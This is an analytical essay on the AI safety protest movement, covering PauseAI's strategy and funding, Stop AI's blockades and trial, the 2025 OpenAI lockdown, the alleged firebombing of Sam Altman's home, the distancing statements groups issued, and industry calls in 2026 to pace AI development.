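Da Rui and Fournes agree with Leicht that a movement could drift, split the public or become generally hostile to technology, but they think good organisation can prevent this. PauseAI's national chapters must follow a common code of conduct and shared messaging guidance, and the central organisation can withdraw their right to use the PauseAI name. Local groups pass important press requests to higher levels of the organisation. PauseAI also refuses to ally with anyone it thinks will encourage violence.

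They see PauseAI as one of several groups with different jobs. Experts explain the danger, policy organisations draft laws and brief politicians, and radicals force the issue onto the agenda. PauseAI organises ordinary people into a constituency that politicians "can actually see and count". This directly answers the comparison with professional football, since it gives activists a separate job and leaves most of the lobbying to professionals.

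The reported results are mostly measures of activity. In PauseAI's first coordinated campaign, 12 national chapters sent thousands of emails to representatives in 14 countries. The French chapter has more than 100 paying members, and about 200 people apply to volunteer across the federation each month. PauseAI had enough money to last only until October 2026. It wanted $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million to grow as planned, and $3.5 million to expand in every area. In the discussion that followed, it said a new donation should keep it going for another two months. If the money ran out, it would go back to relying on volunteers.

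Readers challenged several of these claims. PauseAI had said that people who joined the February march because of present-day harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord" at a meeting afterwards. The attendee who criticised the PauseAI speech was at that meeting and did not see this happen. People sat at tables and listed their concerns, and some listed extinction because they already believed in that risk. The organising groups had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march began. PauseAI would have had a better answer to Leicht if people with other grievances had come to support a pause.

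Another reader had not donated because PauseAI doesn't operate in the United States or China, the countries that matter most for a treaty. An Australian volunteer replied that their country is a major trading partner of China and has fairly good relations with Washington, so it has some influence with both. Da Rui and Fournes hoped to start chapters in Asia but had none yet.

A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, supported funding PauseAI and praised its work in France, but thought its main weakness might be a poor reputation. A CeSIA survey had found that people agreed with slowing or pausing AI. Yet a statement on superintelligence from the Future of Life Institute had attracted much more support than a similar one from PauseAI, and ControlAI seemed better at getting the public to sign up. The commenter wondered whether people were reluctant to associate with PauseAI. They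 may be, but the other groups also have more money and better-known names behind them. PauseAI replied that ControlAI's budget was about ten times its own.

The clearest case of reputational spillover in the discussion was between PauseAI and PauseAI US. Da Rui and Fournes had noted that the two were separate organisations. One reader replied that people would credit or blame each group for what the other did unless one changed its name, whatever disclaimers they gave. Another, davekasten, objected to what he called personal attacks by Elmore on him and other insiders. He said he would not give PauseAI a dollar while it shared a name with her organisation and did not fully describe their common history. He knew the two were legally separate, but he held PauseAI responsible for keeping the name and for refusing his requests to speak out against her.

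### The case for a broader base

Transformer returned to the argument after an attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026. Its essay on "normies" argues that AI safety's habit of working in private left a gap that industry lobbyists, populist politicians and violent individuals have begun to fill. Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI political funds, had reported raising more than $75 million. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First said that Congress would act on AI one way or another, and that the constituencies that had organised would shape the result.

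The alliance that Transformer proposes would start from complaints about job losses, surveillance and data centres and connect them to the larger danger. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly suggests looking for common ground at town halls, unions and churches. Leicht also wants help from groups such as workers and artists, but he would keep their organisations separate from AI safety, while McCoy wants an open alliance.

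A poll that Transformer cites found that extinction came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Transformer concludes that people worried about extinction need allies to get it onto the agenda at all. Leicht could answer that allies who rank it last will be the first to drop it when a bill has to be cut back. When Transformer interviewed him, he admitted there was a huge gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else and said he had no solution.

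The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, hired Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to walk to the labs and burn them down. He later said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the race down. Leicht expected a popular movement to produce overheated remarks of this kind, though this one came from an employee of an insider organisation.

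One of Transformer's readers warned that its approach could turn AI into a left-wing cause, which would not move a Republican administration. The Senate vote supports this warning, because a few Republicans decided the outcome and Republican governors helped persuade them. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* names No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump, as a possible partner. That alliance might bring larger crowds, but it would make working with those governors harder.

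### What legislators have said and done

PauseAI's best-documented approach to politicians is its 2025 British campaign over Google DeepMind's safety commitments. British politicians signed an open letter to Demis Hassabis, which TIME covered extensively. Da Rui and Fournes say TIME's article established that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of its most capable models, without first giving Britain's AI Security Institute access. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to the next major version, Gemini 3 Pro. The timing suggests the campaign may have worked, but Google may have planned this anyway or been responding to the institute itself. The signatures are firmer evidence, because they show that these politicians were willing to put their names to a letter from a group that pickets AI companies when its complaint was specific and easy to check.

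In February 2026 PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament, which eight members attended. Da Rui and Fournes report that one of them, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with PauseAI's position but asked for more public support. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through Parliament, suggested moving the code of practice for general-purpose AI towards conditional restrictions on developing systems beyond certain levels of capability. Da Rui and Fournes credit the conference with prompting his suggestion. PauseAI's German chapter says it has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag.

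PauseAI US arranged meetings with congressional staff for at least 60 people at PauseCon 2026, its conference in Washington. Volunteers asked for a treaty, public statements about extinction risk, and support for a bipartisan Senate bill on evaluating AI risks. Elmore called for "moralizing, confrontational advocacy" in her talk, but the training prepared volunteers for polite, professional conversations. One participant, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had helped with Yudkowsky and Soares's book, left agreeing with the group's platform more than they had expected from online arguments. The participant thought the meetings had made progress but found them hard to judge, because staffers are supposed to be friendly and make visitors feel heard.

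At the same conference, the AI entrepreneur Connor Leahy described a notoriously rude staffer who had asked if he was one of "the idiots who want China to win". Leahy answered that a unilateral pause would obviously be foolish and that the two countries should negotiate, as rivals did in the Cold War. The staffer reportedly seemed interested. In this story, the staffer was hostile to the policy, and became less so when Leahy explained it better.

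Australian volunteers have had some success with even simpler methods. The PauseAI Australia director, a maths teacher with no political connections, started contacting politicians in early 2025 and found that direct, individual communication worked. One letter from a volunteer in Tasmania got a meeting. The director thinks this approach is gradually changing some politicians' views on extinction, though much too slowly, and doesn't name any vote it has changed.

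Neither side has named a legislator who says a street protest changed her mind. Leicht names nobody who stopped listening to a policy group because of protesters. The unnamed officials he describes as dismissive object to the field's funding sources. Transformer quotes a former Biden official who told Politico that people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil", but the official was talking about effective altruists, most of whom have never joined a picket. Da Rui and Fournes name politicians who came to a conference or agreed with a briefing, but none whom a march persuaded. Bricmont's request for more public support comes closest, since a large protest is one way to provide it.

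## Distancing statements after arrests, a reported threat and a firebombing

Leicht warned that opponents would judge everyone in AI safety by a popular movement's worst moments. The worst so far have come in San Francisco, where police arrested members of Stop AI for blocking OpenAI's doors. OpenAI later locked down its offices after a reported threat linked to one of the group's founders, and five months after that a man allegedly threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home. Other groups had to decide how to publicly distance themselves from the people involved and how much to say.

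### The blockades of OpenAI

Stop AI had blocked OpenAI twice before its October 2024 sit-in, which it announced with its claim of a 99% risk of extinction. It told supporters that it had blockaded a road on 12 September and blocked an entrance on 24 September, and that Kirchner and Reichstadter would stand trial in January 2025 over all three protests. The court must have postponed the trial, since no member of the group stood trial in San Francisco until 2026.

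The group returned on 22 February 2025. It had said at least six people would risk arrest, and police arrested three for trespassing, according to FOX LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. In the prosecution's account, given in the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* (2026), protesters chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters, sat down in front of it and refused to move when police told them they could carry on a few feet away on the public pavement.

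Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher in her late sixties, became the first Stop AI member to stand trial. Her lawyer planned to use the necessity defence, which excuses illegal conduct meant to prevent a more serious harm, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). The group wanted a jury to hear about the danger of extinction and wanted Altman as a witness. In November 2025 an investigator for the defence walked on stage during a public interview and served him with a subpoena, but the court quashed it the next month.

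Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley who has long warned about advanced AI, testified. The jury still found Kaufmyn guilty of four misdemeanours in June 2026. The judge dismissed one of them, interfering with a business, on First Amendment grounds, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. She was sentenced to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and ordered to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She went to jail on 14 August.

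Kaufmyn said the verdict made her "disappointed in humans", but it is little evidence of what the jurors thought of AI, because they could have believed everything Russell said and still voted to convict. A necessity defence generally fails if the defendant had a reasonable lawful alternative, and the police had pointed to one a few feet away. The defence is also weaker if the illegal act could not have prevented the harm, and closing one door for an afternoon was not going to stop the development of AGI.

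Some prominent researchers supported Kaufmyn. David Krueger of the University of Montreal spoke at Stop AI's press conference before the trial and urged people to take direct, non-violent action. He founded Evitable, an AI safety non-profit that Stop AI's press coordinator described as loosely affiliated with the group. NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* quotes him saying that Kaufmyn could become "the Rosa Parks of AI risk". Russell said that she had "stood up for her beliefs and is being punished", though IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* cautions that researchers who share her position do not necessarily endorse her tactics. As academics, both men have less to lose from a legislator's disapproval than a think-tank analyst does.

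PauseAI US had ruled out this kind of protest before Stop AI existed. It says it would not let Kirchner and Reichstadter chain themselves to OpenAI's doors and block the exit. The danger of blocking an exit is a stronger objection than the risk of looking fringe, because a chained door can trap people in a fire.

Reichstadter claimed in KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* that the blockades "have gotten attention around the world". But when Kaufmyn's trial opened, only one news outlet, Gazetteer SF, came to the press conference. Her jail term got far more attention, with reports in Britain and India. If few people notice a blockade until a court punishes someone for it, the blockade itself can't do much to harm insiders' reputations or help the cause.

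Stop AI had claimed it could stop AGI by barricading offices, but after her sentencing Kaufmyn said the group was turning from AI companies to the city's legislators, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". She especially hoped for support from Rafael Mandelman, the president of the board of supervisors, who she said had once come to her divorce party.

### The lockdown of November 2025

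The trouble at Stop AI seems to have begun with an argument about the group's message. Morgan (2026) reports in UnHerd that the group had used a banner reading "AI Will Kill Us All". In autumn 2025 it elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who wanted to talk about more than extinction because he thought people who get too scared "just kind of shut down". Kirchner, apparently frustrated by the softer message, stormed out of a planning session in November.

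Stop AI says that Kirchner then assaulted a member who refused to give him access to the group's funds, and that he made statements renouncing non-violence. Goldman identifies the member as Hall. Kirchner disappeared soon afterwards, and no court has tested these allegations.

On Friday 21 November OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside. WIRED reported that a member of the company's communications team wrote on Slack that a man from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". Someone had called 911 shortly before 11 a.m. about a man allegedly making threats near the offices, and a voice on a police recording alleged that he might have bought weapons. According to Goldman, callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices to "murder people". A senior member of OpenAI's security team later told staff there was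 no sign of an active threat, but the company still advised them to remove their badges when leaving and avoid clothes with its logo.

Stop AI and PauseAI US both published statements, which readers of the Effective Altruism Forum discussed alongside WIRED's report. Stop AI had to explain what it knew about a man it had worked with until that week. PauseAI US had to persuade outsiders that it had no connection to him.

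Stop AI said it had expelled Kirchner, kept him from the money, told the police it feared he might be a danger to AI developers, and notified security teams at the major AI companies. The group said its members had met him later on the day of the assault, when he accepted responsibility, and had been in touch with him as late as Thursday evening, but had not thought he was an immediate threat. It said they found his home unlocked and empty on Friday morning. The group also said it knew of no specific threat, which differs from what callers reportedly told police.

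Stop AI probably did more to protect OpenAI's staff by warning the police and the companies than any public statement could have. Its own statement had two flaws. It called Kirchner "one of our members" without mentioning that he had helped found the group. It also ended with a message telling him that, as far as the group knew, he had not "yet crossed a line you can't come back from", followed by "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win."

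A forum user called those last two sentences "really inappropriate" on a day when hundreds of people were worried that Kirchner might hurt them, and said that his time working on AI had to be over. Another user doubted that Stop AI agreed. A third suggested that the group only meant he had not harmed anyone in real life yet, which is hard to reconcile with the assault the group had just described. The second user's doubt turned out to be reasonable, since at the press conference before her trial, Kaufmyn looked into the livestream camera and asked Kirchner to get in touch so that they could "go forward in unity and fight this together".

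The personal message is defensible because, if Kirchner was armed and reading the statement, hearing that he could still turn back might have helped keep people safe. The slogans about winning did not help with that.

PauseAI US had good reason to stress that it was a separate group, since WIRED had named Stop AI, No AGI and Pause AI in one sentence as groups that protested outside AI companies. PauseAI US condemned violence and threats "categorically" and said its volunteers sign an agreement to be non-violent and obey the law. It also said organisers check protest signs and sometimes turn away any with blood or other imagery that people could take as suggesting violence. A volunteer makes sure the crowd doesn't block the pavement.

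PauseAI US also disclosed that it had once worked with Kirchner, who was then organising under the name No AGI, on the 12 February 2024 protest about OpenAI and the Pentagon. This was sensible, because a journalist could have found the connection in old publicity and reported it as something the group was hiding.

The statement could still mislead in two ways. PauseAI US called itself both "PauseAI US" and "PauseAI", so a reader who learned that Stop AI was separate might not realise that the international PauseAI was separate too. Right after condemning a threat of violence, it also explained the split with Stop AI's founders by describing their wish to chain doors, which is very different from threatening to kill people. Members of Stop AI who had only blocked doors could feel that PauseAI US was protecting its own reputation at their expense.

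### The firebombing and the criminal case

Prosecutors allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from a Houston suburb, travelled to San Francisco and threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home at about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026. The device started a small fire at an outside gate and injured nobody. Less than an hour later, Moreno-Gama allegedly hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) set out the allegations for the Associated Press in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*.

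Police say they found incendiary devices, kerosene, a lighter and a document on him. In the document, he allegedly discussed "our impending extinction" from AI, threatened Altman, and wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he "must lead by example".

He faces state charges, including attempted murder, and federal charges over the device and the damage. The state charges could bring 19 years to life in prison, according to Infobae's *El sospechoso del ataque en la casa de Sam Altman* (2026), which also quotes the acting federal prosecutor promising to treat the case as domestic terrorism. The public defender, Diamond Ward, calls the case essentially a property crime. In Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, she accuses the authorities of exploiting "the mental illness of a vulnerable young man". He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder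 and attempted arson on 5 May, Newsday (2026) reported.

*Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. They thought she might be a co-conspirator. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, but if the police are right, it would be wrong to describe the attack as the work of one man.

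On 8 July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). At a preliminary hearing, a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial. Ward said in July that Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and was now getting treatment. His diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which means treatment instead of prosecution, but the defence was not pursuing it at that stage.

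### What the groups said about Altman's attacker

Some commentators online soon described the suspect as a "PauseAI activist". PauseAI replied in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he had joined its public Discord chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None contained an explicit call to violence, but moderators had found one ambiguous and warned him. He had no role in the group, took part in no campaigns, attended no events and received no support. PauseAI banned him after the attack.

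PauseAI also reported that a moderator had started deleting his messages while banning him, which it said was standard, and had stopped once the group realised that investigators might need them. It didn't say how many had already been deleted. The disclosure made PauseAI look bad, but a reader who later heard about the deletions from someone else would have suspected a cover-up.

Goldman quotes one of his posts, from 3 December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." It is unclear whether this post led to the warning. It looks sinister after the attack, but a volunteer recruiting for a march could have written the same sentence.

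Stop AI said he had joined its public forum several months before the attack, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" It said someone answered with a firm yes, and he stopped posting.

On the day of the attack, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, issued a much shorter response, *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). He said he was relieved that nobody was hurt, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible", and urged the authorities to hold whoever was responsible to account. He didn't mention the suspect or argue for any AI policy.

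He also didn't mention that his institute is, as Goldman reports, PauseAI's largest single funder. He may not have known that day that the suspect had any link to PauseAI. Still, this is the sort of financial connection that Leicht wanted policy organisations to avoid. Only a hostile reader would connect a grant to a lawful protest group with an attack by someone who had posted in the group's chat room, but some readers were hostile.

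### The parts of a distancing statement

In a distancing statement, a group can condemn the act, say how it knew the person, describe what it did about him, and defend its cause. The table compares the main statements.

| Statement | Condemnation | Link to the person | The group's own actions | Defence of the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop AI, November 2025 | Disavows Kirchner's actions | A member; last contact the evening before | Expelled him; warned police and AI companies | Closing slogans |
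| PauseAI US, November 2025 | Condemns violence and threats | One joint protest in 2024 | Barred law-breaking; checks volunteers' signs | Brief |
| Future of Life Institute, April 2026 | Condemns the attack | None given | None given | None |
| PauseAI, April 2026 | Condemns all violence and harassment | 34 messages, no role | One warning, then a ban | More than half the text |

A group has to condemn an attack, because people would notice if it didn't, but the condemnation is weak evidence about the group, since an organisation that secretly welcomed the attack would condemn it too. What the group did before the attack is better evidence, because it had no scandal to manage then. PauseAI's warning to Moreno-Gama is therefore stronger evidence than its ban, and Elmore's refusal to let Stop AI's founders break the law is stronger evidence than her statement about it.

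Precise facts, such as the number 34, are useful because other people can check them. The claim "he was never a member" is harder to check, since anyone can join a public chat server and each group defines membership for itself. Stop AI ran into this problem in April, when it said it had removed both Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025. According to Morgan, Reichstadter left in August of that year amid internal disputes. But he spoke at Stop AI's press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, and Gazetteer SF called him "currently affiliated" with the group. He may have come back or may only have been supporting a co-defendant, but either way a reporter who saw him there would have reason to ask what Stop AI meant by "removed."

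The riskiest part of PauseAI's statement is the defence of its cause. PauseAI used most of the statement to argue that many experts share its concern, that the public needs peaceful ways to act on it, and that critics were exploiting the attack. Its supporters may have needed to hear this, but it could look like changing the subject to someone at OpenAI who had just read that a man wanted to burn the building down with people inside. Still, critics were already using the attack against the whole movement, and readers would have heard only from them if PauseAI had kept quiet. PauseAI could have published the facts at once and the argument a few days later.

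In their coverage of the attack, Lozano and Oyekanmi quoted Aguirre's last sentence, about violence having no place in the conversation, and reported the facts PauseAI gave about the suspect's messages. They left out PauseAI's argument for its own existence. This suggests that journalists will use a clear condemnation and a few checkable details from an organisation's statement, and probably not much else.

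A denial can also make people aware of a connection they had never heard of. PauseAI had little choice but to issue one, because the accusation was already circulating. Groups that nobody has accused can keep their statements short, as Aguirre did.

These statements could do little about blame based on shared beliefs rather than membership. The headline on the Associated Press story in Fortune called the accused man "a 20-year-old AI doomer". "Doomer" can mean anyone who thinks AI may cause human extinction, including researchers who have never been near a protest. Even after showing that he wasn't one of its activists, PauseAI couldn't show that he didn't share its fear.

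Elmore was on her way to Washington for a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress when she began getting questions about the attack. She told Goldman that she felt "really smeared". Being associated with an attack takes up an activist group's time and harms its reputation. Elmore did not mention any cancelled meetings, so her experience is evidence that outsiders made the association, but not that they withdrew access because of it.

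### Does talk of extinction invite violence?

After the firebombing, several people blamed the way activists and researchers talk about AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* quotes White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan, who wrote that "doomers" should look seriously at "what they have helped incite". Brooke Jenkins, San Francisco's district attorney, criticised "incendiary rhetoric" without saying whose. Weiss-Blatt charged that such talk can radicalise young followers, though she accepted that Elmore never advocates violence. She saw the November lockdown as a warning that activists had ignored.

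Altman wrote a blog post within hours of the attack. He included a photograph of his husband and child, hoping it would deter the next attacker. He called fear and anxiety about AI "justified" but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* points out that Altman had been using such rhetoric for a decade. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023 he, Hassabis and Amodei signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The columnist condemned the attack but could not see what calming down would mean if the people building the technology still believed these things.

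This makes it harder to blame activists in particular, but it doesn't refute Weiss-Blatt, because extinction talk might be dangerous whoever does it. If Moreno-Gama wrote the document, he could have got his fear from PauseAI's server, a book, the news or Altman himself. Chief executives reach many more people than a protest group does, and their warnings may be more frightening because they know the technology.

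Whether warnings about AI cause violence is a separate question from who is to blame for it. On cause, Weiss-Blatt and the activists could both be largely right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 million people hear that AI may kill everyone, and the warning drives one in 25 million of them to violence. Two people would then carry out attacks they would not otherwise have committed, even though almost everyone who heard the warning was unaffected. Pointing to thousands of peaceful activists therefore doesn't refute the charge that the warnings lead to some violence.

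Whether the warning is true matters in assigning blame. If AI is likely to kill people, keeping quiet about it also puts lives at risk, and someone who gives an honest warning is not responsible for every crime a listener commits. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, which develops talent for AI safety, took roughly this view. He thought it wrong to blame the AI safety community, but said people could misinterpret arguments about such high stakes as "justification for extreme action". He therefore wanted "an active, ongoing effort" to prevent radicalisation.

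If prosecutors are right about the document, it shows which reasons the attacker gave, but not whether he would have attacked if he had never heard of extinction risk. A person in acute psychosis, as Ward describes him, might have found another cause, or might have been especially vulnerable to this one. To measure the effect of the rhetoric, researchers would have to compare similar people who had and had not heard it, and because such attacks are so rare, they would need an enormous number of people.

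Some of the recent violence over AI had no obvious connection with warnings about extinction. Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots at the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers". The police had not named a suspect or a motive. The Bridging Divides Initiative, a Princeton group that tracks political violence, had counted at least six cases in a year in which local officials were threatened or harassed over AI policy or data centres. Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, has found that a growing number of Americans tolerate violence in support of their beliefs.

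Two days after the firebombing, someone fired a shot from a car near Altman's home. OpenAI said the shot was unrelated, and police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently discharging a firearm, according to The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing*.

Asking people to stop talking about extinction would mean asking many of them to hide what they think. But some ways of talking about it seem more likely to encourage violence than others. At the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, Krueger said AI companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". He was calling for non-violent action, but most people think it is acceptable to use force against someone holding a gun to their head. Sherman's remark about burning down the labs suggested violence more directly.

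How certain people are of extinction probably also affects whether they turn to violence. Someone who believes that extinction is almost certain, that it will come soon and that no lawful method can stop it has no reason left to be patient, unlike someone who thinks the risk is 10% and a treaty is possible. If so, the accuracy that critics asked of Stop AI over its 99% figure might also make violence a little less likely, though nobody has tested this.

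### PauseAI's argument about isolated individuals

PauseAI replied that the alternative to "organised, peaceful movements" is desperate people acting alone, with nobody to urge restraint or offer them something peaceful to do. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, likewise told Goldman that non-violent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, lent this view some support, warning that ignoring people's concerns about technology can breed resentment and, at the margins, violence. He also thought it wrong to blame attacks on the mere existence of protest groups.

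Platformer applied a similar argument to the companies. It argued that people who believe they can control AI through votes and laws will be less likely to turn to violence. But OpenAI had lobbied against California's SB 1047 and for a weaker EU AI Act, and had backed an Illinois bill that would limit its liability for serious harm.

PauseAI's claim depends on two effects that pull in opposite directions. A movement may restrain people who are already frightened, but its warnings also frighten new people. Let m be the number who would be frightened anyway, n the number the movement adds, and d the proportion by which it reduces each frightened person's chance of turning violent. There is less violence with the movement than without it only if:

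(m + n)(1 − d) < m, or equivalently n/m < d/(1 − d)

If the movement halves each person's chance of violence, it reduces violence overall as long as it less than doubles the number of frightened people. If it cuts the chance by a fifth, the increase in that number has to be less than a quarter. Nobody knows any of these quantities for AI. But as the news gets more alarming, more people would be frightened even without the movement, so its contribution to the fear matters less. This helps PauseAI's case.

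Neither man fits the argument neatly. If the allegations are true, Moreno-Gama did act as an isolated individual, since he had never attended a PauseAI event. But he had found two peaceful groups, both of which had told him that violence was unacceptable, so he had a peaceful outlet and didn't take it. Kirchner was not isolated. He had founded an organisation committed to non-violence and worked in it for over a year, and by its account he still turned against its principles.

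Yet Kirchner's colleagues knew him well enough to see that something was wrong. They refused him the money, called the police and warned the companies. A man planning violence alone has no colleagues to do this. Stop AI's response is therefore the best evidence for PauseAI's argument, though it shows that a group can notice danger more than that it can keep someone from becoming dangerous.

Moderators on a public forum have less information to act on. When Moreno-Gama asked whether talking about violence would get him banned, Stop AI's answer kept such talk off its forum, and he went quiet. The moderators might have learned more by briefly asking why he wanted to know, although a volunteer would need some training to write that reply and someone to pass his answer on to.

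## Activists' criticism of insiders and the insiders' own calls for a slowdown in 2026

In June 2026 Holly Elmore criticised people in AI safety by name for joining AI companies or, as she saw it, covering for them. She was being interviewed by Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and is a member of PauseAI US. Elmore thought that insiders, who had spent three years warning that activists could damage the cause's reputation, were lending that reputation to the companies.

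### Elmore's case against working with AI companies

In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Elmore told Shapira that she had called Joe Carlsmith a "sellout". Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, had recently joined Anthropic. "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic," she said. She described the work of Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, as regulatory capture, which normally means that an industry has won over the people meant to regulate it. The interview also covered her quarrels with Dean Ball of OpenAI, Amanda Askell of Anthropic, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Shapira himself.

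Elmore thinks many core people in the field own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI and, at some level, hope their company wins. She wants elected governments to deal with the danger through democracy and diplomacy. She says Anthropic's safety staff talk about getting humanity safely into an era of superhuman AI without asking who would control it. She likened this to a coup against everyone on Earth. She put the chance of disaster at 50 to 60% and compared AI development to a speeding train with no brakes. She doesn't trust the reasons people give for not stopping it first.

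Elmore had made a related complaint about respectability the previous September. According to the notes to Doom Debates' *These Effective Altruists Betrayed Me* (2025), she said insiders cared more about their reputation in tech circles than about lowering the risk. On the Effective Altruism Forum, she accused many readers of valuing "being part of a tech elite" above what happens to the world. If she is right, a respected safety researcher helps an AI company even when the research achieves nothing, because the company can tell legislators that people who fear extinction are content to work there.

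Insiders do have a financial incentive, which is a reason to check their arguments but doesn't refute them. A researcher may sincerely believe that Anthropic will build powerful systems anyway and that it's better to have careful people working there. Speculating about motives can't show whether such a person reduces the danger more than they add to it, because that depends on facts outsiders rarely see, such as which releases the safety staff delayed or changed.

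The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that access limits what people say. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse spent a year as a communications officer at Britain's AI Security Institute and then went independent "to speak her mind unfiltered", according to Shapira (2026), in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*. The job evidently didn't impair her judgement, but the public didn't hear all of her views while she held it.

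Elmore's work now depends on access too. She had just moved from San Francisco to Washington because PauseAI US was protesting less at company buildings and doing more to help constituents talk to their representatives. A group that wants a second meeting with a senator's staff has some reason to soften its message. Elmore could reply that senators are accountable to voters and don't pay her in shares. That makes the temptation smaller for her than for an Anthropic employee, but policy insiders face the same one.

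### Burned bridges

In his notes on the June interview, Shapira asks whether Elmore risks "burning bridges with allies for little benefit", or whether AI safety needs a moral conscience. He says he pushed back when she psychoanalysed people, but credits her with a record of shifting the Overton window.

He raised the objection only as a question, but some evidence supports it. The forum user davekasten had refused to give money to the international PauseAI, which she doesn't run, partly because of what he called her personal attacks. On the other hand, Shapira was on her list himself and still called himself a member in good standing.

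The benefits are harder to identify. Public criticism might deter someone from taking a job at Anthropic or push a doubtful employee to leave, but it might also make doubtful employees less willing to talk to activists. Jacob Coxon worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic before resigning in September 2026 over the industry's approach to safety. By November he was protesting outside his former employer's headquarters. Anyone who had dismissed him in June would have lost a valuable ally, although Elmore could fairly say that he did what she thinks all AI company employees should do.

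Her criticism would do less harm if she criticized people's actions rather than their character. Others can use evidence to argue about whether someone can work at Anthropic and be serious about safety, but they can only take sides when she calls Askell egocentric and hubristic.

### Company staff call for a slower pace

A month after the interview, employees of the AI companies issued their own warning in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which Shapira says had more than 1,300 signatories. In August, IBTimes UK cited a Guardian report on what was evidently the same letter, in which researchers warned of a "real risk" that AI's abilities could accelerate beyond humanity's power to understand or control them.

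Coxon's resignation then brought the subject to a much larger audience. He warned that superintelligent AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported an online panic as millions of people learned that leading researchers routinely put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more, and said lawmakers and investors were now asking why anyone was racing to build such a technology.

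On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also accept evaluators.

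After this it was difficult to dismiss the fear of extinction as a fringe belief. A legislator who might have thought it bizarre when a picketer raised it in 2023 could now hear it from the head of the company being picketed. Anthropic also told investors, in its share listing documents, that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list remote dangers in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this doesn't show how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. Activists can still quote it to anyone who calls the idea science fiction.

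### How pacing differs from a pause

The executives had moved much closer to the activists' view of the danger than to their view of the remedy. A pause would stop companies from training more capable systems, whereas pacing would let them continue, perhaps more slowly and with outsiders watching. The presence of an evaluator at Anthropic does not in itself stop any training run.

Suppose, for illustration, that some measure of AI ability doubles every six months. In three years it would grow 64-fold. At half that speed, it would grow eightfold in three years and take six years to grow 64-fold. The extra three years would help mainly if researchers used them to learn how to control the systems. A pause would delay the next advance until researchers had learned this, however long it took.

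Some protesters wanted a conditional pause. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, leads a group called Stop the AI Race. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reports that about 400 people joined its march in San Francisco on 11 July. Their single demand was that the head of every major lab commit publicly to pausing if every other major lab credibly did the same. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had answered "I think so" in January when an interviewer asked him about a collective pause. Other protesters want to ban recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design and train their successors with little or no human involvement.

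| Who | What they ask for | Would training stop? |
|---|---|---|
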